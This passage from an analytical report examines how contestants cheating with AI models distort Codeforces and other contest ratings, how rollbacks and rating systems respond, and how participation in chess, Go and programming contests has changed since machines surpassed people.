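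The Codeforces formula gives the price of those nine places. Its geometric mean halves the effect on a logarithmic scale, and its half-step towards the target rating halves the effect again. An expected place changes at most tenfold for every 400 rating points. So a contestant pushed down from place a to place b loses at least about

400 × ½ × ½ × log10(b/a) = 100 × log10(b/a)

| Place without the ten accounts | Place with them | Rating points lost, at least |
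|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 28 |
| 100 | 109 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.4 |

Cheats only push honest contestants' ratings down, so their effect doesn't average out over many contests as bad luck does. A commenter under an early 2025 post by DNR argued otherwise, saying that cheats are too few to matter because a rating converges to its proper value over many contests. If ten fresh accounts like these appeared in every round and nobody else's rating changed, the rating of a contestant who should come 100th would settle at least 15 points too low, and that of one who should come 10th at least 110 points too low.

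A cheat does the most damage to other people's ratings while their own is still low. Once the cheat's account reaches 2600, the formula gives it a 98% chance of beating someone rated 1900, so that person loses almost no points by finishing below it. A banned cheat who opens a new account starts the process again.

Closing cheaters' accounts can also remove points from the pool. Codeforces keeps the total from growing, so any points a cheater gains come from other people. If ten cheaters' accounts rose from 1500 to 2600 and Codeforces closed those accounts without recalculating anyone's rating, the 11,000 points they had gained would disappear.

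The loss then spreads to people who never played a cheat, as a user explains in the Lichess thread *game against cheaters*. Suppose a cheat has pushed an honest player's rating 20 points below their real level. If the next opponent has the same real strength and a correct rating, the rating formula gives that opponent an expected score of 0.529, but they will average 0.5. In a system that multiplies the difference between actual and expected score by 20, the opponent loses about 0.6 rating points per game. Chess sites limit this by refunding points lost to cheats, though users in the thread complain that the refunds are incomplete.

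The effect of cheats also depends on where they are in the table, since by the formula they lower the ratings of people near the top far more. In *Cheating statistics*, Christine- (2025) found that only 5.3% of about 2,070 accounts in the volunteers' database of Codeforces cheats were rated 1900 or higher. Christine- warned that stronger contestants probably hide their cheating better, and noticed a bump in accounts rated between 1600 and 1700, perhaps people who had stopped after reaching the rank they wanted for a job application.

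By autumn 2025 the top division had the same problem. DNR reported that AI had solved at least seven problems of a top-division round, enough for a fast cheat to finish fourth or better, and that cheats had beaten Korotkevich in the two latest such rounds. DNR concluded that "Ratings don't have much value any more". One commenter guessed from account histories that cheats made up over a fifth of the top 100 in such rounds, even after Codeforces had removed those it caught. Even if the guess is too high, a few cheats at that level do an honest contestant a lot of harm.

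### Rollbacks

Codeforces tries to repair the damage with rollbacks, recalculating ratings without the cheats. -is-this-fft- described the process in 2024. Codeforces updates ratings soon after a round, because contestants start complaining if they wait more than about six hours. The plagiarism check follows, usually within days, and seems to need a lot of human work. Codeforces then marks a cheat's submissions as "skipped". Some time later it withdraws recent rating changes, posts a notice that they will return soon, and recalculates them.

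Until then, a removed account may show no solved problems but still have a rating gain for the same round. In the thread *Bug in codeforces rating calculation*, a user found an account that still had its gain two months after the contest.

A rollback also has to cover every later round, because each round's ratings are calculated from those the previous round produced. Five days after Global Round 29, XG0000 (2025) pointed out in *When would delta rating of Global Round 29 re-update?* that Codeforces had corrected the standings but not the ratings, and that each new contest would make the ratings harder to correct.

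Honest contestants often gain little rating when cheats are removed. By the formula above, removing 124 accounts above ink65536 after the Good Bye 2025 round added only about 2 points to ink65536's rating. A commenter who rose from 604th to 568th would have gained about 3. The commenter had a larger share of the accounts above them removed, 6% against 4%, but two results are too few to show where in the table most cheats were.

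In spring 2026 contestants complained that Codeforces was taking too long to correct ratings. In *When will the ratings of problems and cheaters be calculated?*, jerrywang0916 (2026) wrote on 5 May that 36 days and nine contests had passed since the sponsored Nebius Round 2 without a recalculation. This user counted 3,462 removals, about 3.9% of the entries in the rounds listed. The number of cheaters is probably lower, because one account can appear in several rounds. Two of the six subtractions behind the count start from the same total of 15,059 entrants, so one may be an error.

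A rollback can also confuse the people it helps. In *When will the rating rollback bug that caused performance to decrease*, a contestant complained that their place had improved but their performance rating had fallen. This may not be a bug, because a performance rating depends on the ratings of everyone else in the round, which a rollback also changes.

LeetCode, a site that many programmers use to prepare for job interviews, now keeps new accounts out of its global ranking for their first five contests. Under its *Contest Rating Rule Updates* (2026), in force since 27 April, each of those contests is worth between −20 and 70 points, depending on the account's percentile. The account then starts at 1500 plus the total, so even five finishes in the top 5% give only 1850. LeetCode cited the integrity and accuracy of its ratings as its reasons and did not mention AI. The rule makes a throwaway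 account less rewarding, but it protects honest contestants only if LeetCode also ignores new accounts when it calculates everyone else's rating changes, which the company did not promise.

### Have the ratings drifted?

If hidden machine users take points from honest contestants, ratings should fall over time. Nobody appears to have published a systematic measurement of this for Codeforces in 2025 and 2026, but the top ratings offer limited evidence of a decline. The ten highest averaged 3637 in September 2024, led by Korotkevich at 4009, and 3512 in May 2026, led by Benq at 3792.

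That is a fall of about 125 points, but it is weak evidence. Each list covers only ten people, and some of the 2024 names were missing in 2026, perhaps because they had stopped competing. Korotkevich alone accounts for more than 50 points of the fall in the average, and his results may have worsened for ordinary reasons.

Ratings also drift for reasons unrelated to machines. In 2020 Codeforces lowered the rating it assigns to newcomers from 1500 to 1400. As newcomers replace people who leave, that change alone should eventually lower all ratings by about 100 points.

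Chess has had a bigger problem with children who improve quickly. Suppose a child rated 1400 improves to a real strength of 1800 between tournaments and then plays an adult correctly rated 1800. The adult's expected score is 0.91 based on their ratings, but the adult will actually average 0.5, and so will lose about 8 points per game on average at FIDE's usual K-factor of 20. The Elo formula treats the child the same as a cheat with a new account. But the child's improvement is real, so the right remedy is to raise the child's rating quickly. FIDE does this by doubling the K-factor for most juniors.

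Ratings kept sinking, and in March 2024 FIDE raised every standard rating below 2000 in one step, by 40% of its distance from 2000. A player rated 1000 went to 1400, and one rated 1900 to 1940. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, a Lichess blog post using data from March 2024 to June 2025, argues that deflation continued, along with volatility caused by juniors and mismatches between countries.

FIDE sometimes has to undo results too. In a case that involved no machine, FIDE (2026) removed a match from its March list because the organisers had not registered it 30 days in advance, as the rules require when a player is rated above 2700. As a result, Sergey Karjakin, a former challenger for the world title, dropped off the list of active players.

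### The machine as a ruler

A machine that is stronger than everyone can also help with ratings, because it can grade how well a person plays regardless of who won. The studies of Go professionals did this by measuring the average loss of winning chance per move.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) turned such grades into ratings on the Elo scale for chess. They wanted an engine so much stronger than the best people that it could serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) argues for judging decisions rather than results because results depend on the opponent and on luck, and there are too few of them. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, which fixes a rating to within about 40 points either way, but those games contain perhaps 1,500 moves worth grading.

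Regan's current method, set out in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, starts from a few parameters that describe a player, such as sensitivity to small differences between moves. From these, a model calculates the probability that the player will choose each legal move. Suppose a position has three sensible moves: the best one, one that is worse by 0.1 of a pawn, and one that is worse by 0.4. With invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

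| | Best move | Worse by 0.1 | Worse by 0.4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club player | 55% | 33% | 12% | 0.081 |
| Master | 73% | 26% | 1% | 0.030 |

For a set of games, the method finds the parameters that make the model's expected losses and matches with the engine equal the player's actual ones. It then converts those parameters to a number on the Elo scale, called an Intrinsic Performance Rating. The conversion dates from 2019, and Regan notes that it is noisy, especially below 1250.

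A fixed conversion could show whether ratings have drifted by comparing how well players rated 2000 play today with how well players rated 2000 played when the conversion was made. Someone who copies an engine's moves also gets an excellent intrinsic rating, so a high one alone doesn't prove skill. But play far above a person's ordinary rating is a warning sign of cheating, and Regan's test uses the same model to measure how unlikely such play is.

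Backgammon players rely on such a measure more than chess players do, because dice make individual results unreliable. A program calculates how many points each decision loses compared with the best one, where a point is the game's basic stake. The usual performance rating is the average loss per decision, excluding decisions with no real choice, multiplied by 500. A player who loses a total of 0.3 points over 40 decisions averages 0.0075, for a performance rating of 3.75. Lower is better, and a rating below about 4 is world class. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body grants titles, including Grandmaster, for low average ratings over many recorded tournament matches.

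A player can lower their average on this measure by steering towards simple positions, and an opponent can raise it by creating hard problems. Regan's model partly avoids this weakness because its probabilities depend on the position, so an error in a difficult position counts for less against the player.

### Does programming have an equivalent?

A stronger machine would not be enough to rate programmers this way. The system that Ficek and colleagues built for the 2026 IOI outscored every contestant, but the setters already had correct solutions and the judge already marked programs reliably. The chess and backgammon measures also need a long series of decisions, each with a measurable loss. A commenter under Um_nik's post pointed out that a contestant hands in a single text file, with no record of the mistakes made along the way.

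Heuristic contests come closer, since every submission gets a score and a machine's best score could serve as the reference. But a person may revise a program only a dozen times in four hours. Each problem also has its own scoring formula, so 80% of the machine's score might be excellent on one problem and poor on another. AtCoder would need rated people's results to tell how good a score is on a given problem.

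Another way to keep cheats from distorting ratings, proposed by _ahat in 2025, is to measure each contestant against the problems instead of the other entrants. Trusted testers would solve each problem beforehand and give it a rating. A contestant's result would depend only on which problems they solved and how fast, so cheats who placed higher would not affect it. For example, suppose a round has problems rated 1200, 1500, 1800, 2100 and 2400, and a contestant solves three. Leaving speed aside, their result would be about 1954, the rating at which the Elo formula's chances of solving each of the five problems add up to 3.

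A commenter objected that testers can't tell a 1700 problem from an 1800 one without seeing how many people solve it in a contest. The arithmetic supports this. Even with 20 testers rated close to the problem's difficulty, where results are most informative, the estimate would have a standard error of about 78 points. Cutting that to 20 points would take about 300 testers, all of whom would have to keep the problem secret. Any error in the problems' ratings would also cause errors in the contestants' ratings.

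Cheating would distort problem ratings based on solve counts from the round itself. Suppose 1,000 people rated 1900 attempt a problem whose true rating is 3000. Fewer than two of them should solve it. If 30 of them use a model that can solve it, the count rises to about 32, and the problem appears to be rated about 2500. Codeforces rates its problems after each round, so it needs standings free of cheating to rate problems as well as contestants.

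## Do people keep competing once machines are better?

Far more people play chess now than when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Go has become less popular in Japan and South Korea, but in Japan the decline began decades before AlphaGo. Machines have led the main programming contests for little more than a year, and participant counts so far show no collapse.

None of these counts can show what caused a rise or fall. The study of early chess computers could separate their effect from other changes because Soviet players did not have them. Later engines, Go programs and language models reached nearly everyone at once, so there is no comparison group.

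### Chess since Deep Blue

FIDE's rating list held a few tens of thousands of players in the late 1990s and holds several hundred thousand today. FIDE caused part of that growth by admitting weaker players. The minimum rating for the list fell from about 2000 around the time of the Deep Blue match to 1000 by 2012. FIDE (2026) notes that the list appeared once a year in the 1970s, and it now comes out every month.

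Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, but those totals include abandoned accounts and count some people more than once. According to the site's cheating reports, the 152,000 accounts it closed in January 2026 were 0.52% of its active users, so it had about 29 million active users.

Much of the growth in online chess came in two bursts. The first began in 2020, when lockdowns kept people at home, grandmasters streamed their games on Twitch, and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a series about a fictional champion. The second came in the winter of 2022–23, when one attraction was Mittens, a Chess.com bot drawn as a cartoon cat, which had a displayed rating of 1 but beat nearly everyone. By then phones had been able to beat grandmasters for over ten years, so the strength of engines can't explain the timing of either burst, though it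 evidently didn't keep newcomers away.

Spectators have stayed with human players too. World championship matches between people draw large audiences online, while the Top Chess Engine Championship has a small following of enthusiasts, even though its engines play far better chess than any world champion.

### Go and shogi

Japan had more than ten million Go players in the early 1980s and roughly 2.5 million in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, according to the country's annual leisure survey. The survey changed its method in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the number clearly fell. It dropped further after 2016, and nobody knows whether it would have dropped as fast without AlphaGo.

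In South Korea, Myongji University has stopped admitting students to its Go department, the only one in the country, after years of falling interest in the game. Go schools in China reported more pupils after the AlphaGo matches, though they sell lessons and so have a reason to report growth. Players in both countries could use the same programs, so the difference probably has more to do with schools, careers and rival pastimes than with the programs.

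In May 2017 the shogi program Ponanza completed its match victory over the Meijin, and in June the 14-year-old Sota Fujii won his 29th professional game in a row, a record. Fujii went on to hold all eight major titles at once in 2023, and the game's audience grew as he rose. Japanese fans use the word *mirushō* for people who watch shogi but don't play it, and who are therefore missing from counts of players.

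### What the champions said

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, aged 36. He told South Korea's Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". This is the clearest case of a leading player citing machines as a reason to quit, but Lee had also quarrelled for years with the Korean Go authorities and had left the professional players' association in 2016.

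Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in 2015, went on to advise DeepMind and said that playing the program had changed how he saw the game and improved his results. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's games had inspired him to change his style. When he gave up the world title three years later, he said he was no longer motivated to play another championship match. His complaint was about the match and its months of preparation more than about engines.

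The competitive programmer Um_nik had heard a prediction that models would solve problems at his level within a year, and that he would change his mind about them once this affected him. After Codeforces Global Round 29, he wrote that the first part had come true but the second had not. He is one of the strongest contestants in the world, so a cheat with a good model can push him down the standings.

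These are a few famous people who had already succeeded. A teenager deciding whether to spend ten years on Go or algorithms faces a different choice, and we rarely hear from those who decide against it.

### Counting programming contestants

The 336 rated Codeforces rounds from 2022 to 2025 that Pan and colleagues analysed had an average of about 14,400 entrants. In spring 2026, a contestant counting removed cheats listed figures for six rounds, which imply about 15,000 entrants a round. The comparison is rough because the mix of easy and hard rounds may differ, but it shows no sign of a large drop in participation.

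Individual results pages also suggest that people keep competing. One contestant's Codeforces page lists 29,154th place in a Div. 4 round in August 2024, so at least that many people took part. Other Codeforces pages list 22,762nd place in a Div. 4 round in October 2025 and 24,054th place in a Div. 3 round in January 2026. These are minimum turnouts that depend on how badly one person did, so they can't be read as a trend. The later two show that beginners' rounds still drew more than 20,000 people after machines had won the ICPC finals.

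New people were also still joining. *Behavioral Differences Between Active and Inactive Users in Competitive Programming* (Ruhan, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) sampled Codeforces accounts in June 2026 and kept those that had entered at least five rated contests and never reached a rating of 1500. Half of the 3,421 active accounts were less than 18.7 months old, so they were registered after early December 2024, when reasoning models were already available and Codeforces had already banned them from rounds. Some of these accounts may belong to banned cheats who came back, and beginners' accounts are always fairly young, but so many recent accounts would be unlikely if the site had stopped attracting people.

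The same study compared active users with 908 accounts it labelled inactive because they had submitted nothing for at least three months. The inactive users had solved fewer problems per contest, with a median of 5.95 against 7.80, and the judge had accepted slightly fewer of their attempts. The differences were small. Given one active and one inactive account, a model trained on such measures could tell which was which about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So people's results are a weak predictor of who will leave, and the logs don't record why they do. Ruhan and colleagues also sampled at a single date, so they can't say whether leaving has become more common.

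The available figure for AtCoder covers only its league for Japanese school students, which had 598 registered participants between October 2025 and March 2026, according to AtCoder (2026). A single season is not enough to show a trend.

The student championships look healthy, though fewer countries take part. ICPC counts 60,948 students from 3,148 institutions in its 2026 season, against about 50,000 students from nearly 3,100 universities in 2018. The number of countries fell from 111 to 103 over the same period. The 2026 season had 35,480 teams, but the number of students is a more useful figure because a season has several rounds and, with three members to a team, the average student must have been on about 1.75 teams.

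Raxmatullayeva reported that the 2026 IOI drew 386 contestants from 97 countries, which the host country's announcement described as a record. Another count, of 375 contestants from 92 countries, may leave out some who registered but did not compete. Each country can normally send only four people, so attendance mostly depends on how many countries can pay for the trip, and it would hardly change if half the world's young programmers lost interest.

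Two other counts have fallen. Advent of Code (2025) lists 66,992 people who had finished both halves of the seventh puzzle, over a fifth fewer than the 86,468 in Advent of Code (2024). But the organiser had just cut the event from 25 days to 12 and removed the global leaderboard, the puzzles differed in difficulty, and late solvers had been adding to the 2024 count for months. Canada's open mathematics competition lost 14% of its participants in 2025, according to *Math Contests in Decline?* (2026), which finds that nearly all the Canadian contests it follows have shrunk recently. It attributes this to declining interest and does not test whether AI is a cause.

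A rising number of participants can also be misleading, because people can submit a model's work as their own. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) describes the logs of a student hacking contest, where more people began taking part in categories in which beginners had rarely succeeded. It gives AI as the most likely cause. If so, part of the growth came from people asking a model for answers.

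### Contests that ended

In early 2023, shortly after laying off about 12,000 people, Google announced that it was ending its programming contests. These included Code Jam, which had run since 2003, and Hash Code, a team event with 128,000 registered participants in 2021. AI is not a convincing reason for the closures, because the best AI system for such problems was then about as good as the median Codeforces entrant.

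Meta's Hacker Cup began in 2011 as a way to find engineers to hire. In *Meta Hacker Cup 2025*, SecondThread (2025) promised the usual T-shirts and cash prizes for a "human track", and the final took place that December. The contest is now inactive, and it is unclear whether AI had anything to do with that.

Khan Academy, a free education site, has paused its programming contests until at least the start of the 2026 school year. It wrote in *An Update on Programming Contests* that "the world of tech continues to shift" and that contests must be sustainable for volunteers, which may or may not be an indirect reference to AI. Among the closures in this report, only the organisers of the Atari Homebrew Awards plainly blamed language models.

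Sponsors have mostly stayed. In January 2025 MikeMirzayanov announced that Codeforces' title sponsor, the TON Foundation, had extended and expanded its support. Pay for writing a combined round rose to 1,150 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar). At the end of that year he thanked the trading firm XTX Markets for continuing to fund the Global Rounds, including the one that AI cheating had spoiled.

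There are also new in-person finals, which partly answer the complaint that adults have nowhere supervised to compete:

- wincent_dragon (2025) reported on a final in Bratislava for 20 people, with no internet access and a first prize of €10,000.
- MidnightCodeCup (2026), in *Midnight Code Cup is Back*, invited 30 teams to a 24-hour contest in Belgrade, with OpenAI among the sponsors.
- The finals of the Universal Cup (2026) brought 23 teams to a Huawei site in Shanghai. Korotkevich was on the winning team with Andrew He and Kevin Sun, who had taken the top two places in Bratislava.

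These events hold a few hundred people at most, and the Belgrade teams had to qualify online first.

### Why people enter

How much a motive suffers from stronger machines depends largely on who has to believe the result.

People who compete for enjoyment don't need anyone else to believe their results. A commenter under the 2024 post by di_z argued that a programming contest is really between the problem setter and the contestant, and that the other entrants are incidental. On that view, it doesn't matter if a machine solves the problem faster. Machines can still spoil the fun when the rules let them do the interesting part. AtCoder said it was considering a human-only division partly because the appeal of a long heuristic contest lies in forming ideas, testing them and improving the solution. Contestants differ about which part is interesting. Xu Qiwen, a gold medallist at the 2026 IOI,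 told Raxmatullayeva that he and others spent more than two of their five hours turning solutions into code, and that AI could leave them more time for thinking.

People who compete to learn need only a reliable measure of their own progress. The IOI's president, Tan, told Raxmatullayeva that AI makes the foundations more important, because people without them can't use the tools properly. Tan has an interest in saying so, since he runs an olympiad for young programmers, but many contestants agree with him. Ratings may not give them a reliable measure, though. One commenter in di_z's thread pointed out that if cheats distort the ratings, honest contestants can't tell from their own ratings whether they are improving.

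Status depends on what other contestants believe. They see the coloured names, know roughly what each colour takes, and can look through someone's past rounds if a result seems odd. Another commenter dismissed the worry as "vanity of acquiring colors" and suggested doing nothing, since nobody can steal a person's intelligence. That is fair advice for honest contestants, though it won't console one who has worked for years to reach a red rating.

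Employers and universities have the least evidence for judging a rating. They see only a number that a stranger earned at home and has reason to inflate, so a small amount of cheating can make it much less reliable. If 200 of 10,000 entrants can reach a certain rating honestly and another 100 reach it with a model, only 1% of entrants have cheated, but they make up a third of the people with that rating. The people most tempted to cheat are also the most likely to put the rating on a job application.

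### Ratings as credentials

Contest results have value on the job market, and contest sites earn money from it. AtCoder's page for a beginners' contest in July 2026 links to the company's job service and asks entrants to vote for their favourite employers; the company uses the resulting ranking in advertising and sales (AtCoder, 2026). The National University of Singapore has required a Codeforces rating of at least 1559 for its competitive programming course. *Constructor Open Cup 2026* (MikeMirzayanov, 2026) advertised a four-hour online contest with a scholarship for a bachelor's degree as a prize.

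A false rating has different consequences in these cases. A student who gets into the Singapore course with one will still face the problems in class. A scholarship is worth thousands of euros a year, so a university that awards one on an online result has good reason to test the winners again in person.

Employers have begun to adjust, though the evidence is more about interviews than ratings. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person interview round to check that candidates know the fundamentals. Meta instead began testing a coding interview in which candidates may use an AI assistant. Both approaches let the company watch candidates work, which it cannot do by looking at a rating. In 2024, a commenter in di_z's thread predicted that recruiters would stop trusting ratings and that cheats would gain nothing because interviews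 are supervised.

Ratings earned without supervision have lost value, but they can still get someone an interview that a more honest applicant then misses. The trading firms and AI companies that sponsor the in-person finals presumably do so partly to meet good programmers, so they seem to think contest skill is still worth finding.

di_z proposed keeping two ratings. Everyone would have a "virtual" rating, and people who also compete in person would have a "verified-human" one. If someone performs at 2000 in a supervised contest and at 2200 online a week later, both ratings rise. If they perform at 3000 online, only the virtual rating does, until a supervised result of at least 2800 backs it up. An employer could then ignore the virtual rating, and hobbyists could ignore the verified one. The scheme needs many more supervised contests than exist, and di_z suggested that OpenAI should pay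 for them, since it had trained its models on the contests' problems. OpenAI did become a sponsor of the Belgrade final, but 30 teams won't verify many ratings.

### Is chess a fair comparison?

One reason to hope that human contests will last is that people watch and play against other people. Cars didn't end running races, and chess engines didn't end human chess. Chess.com's 29 million active users mostly play at home, unsupervised, and could open an engine in another tab. Most evidently don't, or at least not often enough to drive the others away. So a game can survive, and even grow, without supervision, as long as most of its players have little to gain from cheating.

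Competitive programming is in a weaker position than chess. A chess fan can follow a game on the board with the help of an evaluation bar, while a programming final shows a few people typing and a table that changes every half hour. Programming therefore has few spectators, and spectators fund professional chess. The 2024 world chess championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million, while first prize in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final was one million yen, or several thousand dollars. Programming contests get much of their money from companies that want to hire, and these companies now have most reason to doubt ratings earned without supervision.

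Go's decline in Japan suggests that spectators alone don't keep people playing a game. Go had television coverage, newspaper sponsors and salaried professionals, yet it lost most of its Japanese players, and most of that loss came before any program could beat a professional. Shogi had similar support there and found a new audience through one teenage player.

AtCoder (2026) announced that from August 2026 it would license contestants' programs, including past submissions, to AI companies as training data. It said it needed the money to keep its contests free. Contestants can opt out.
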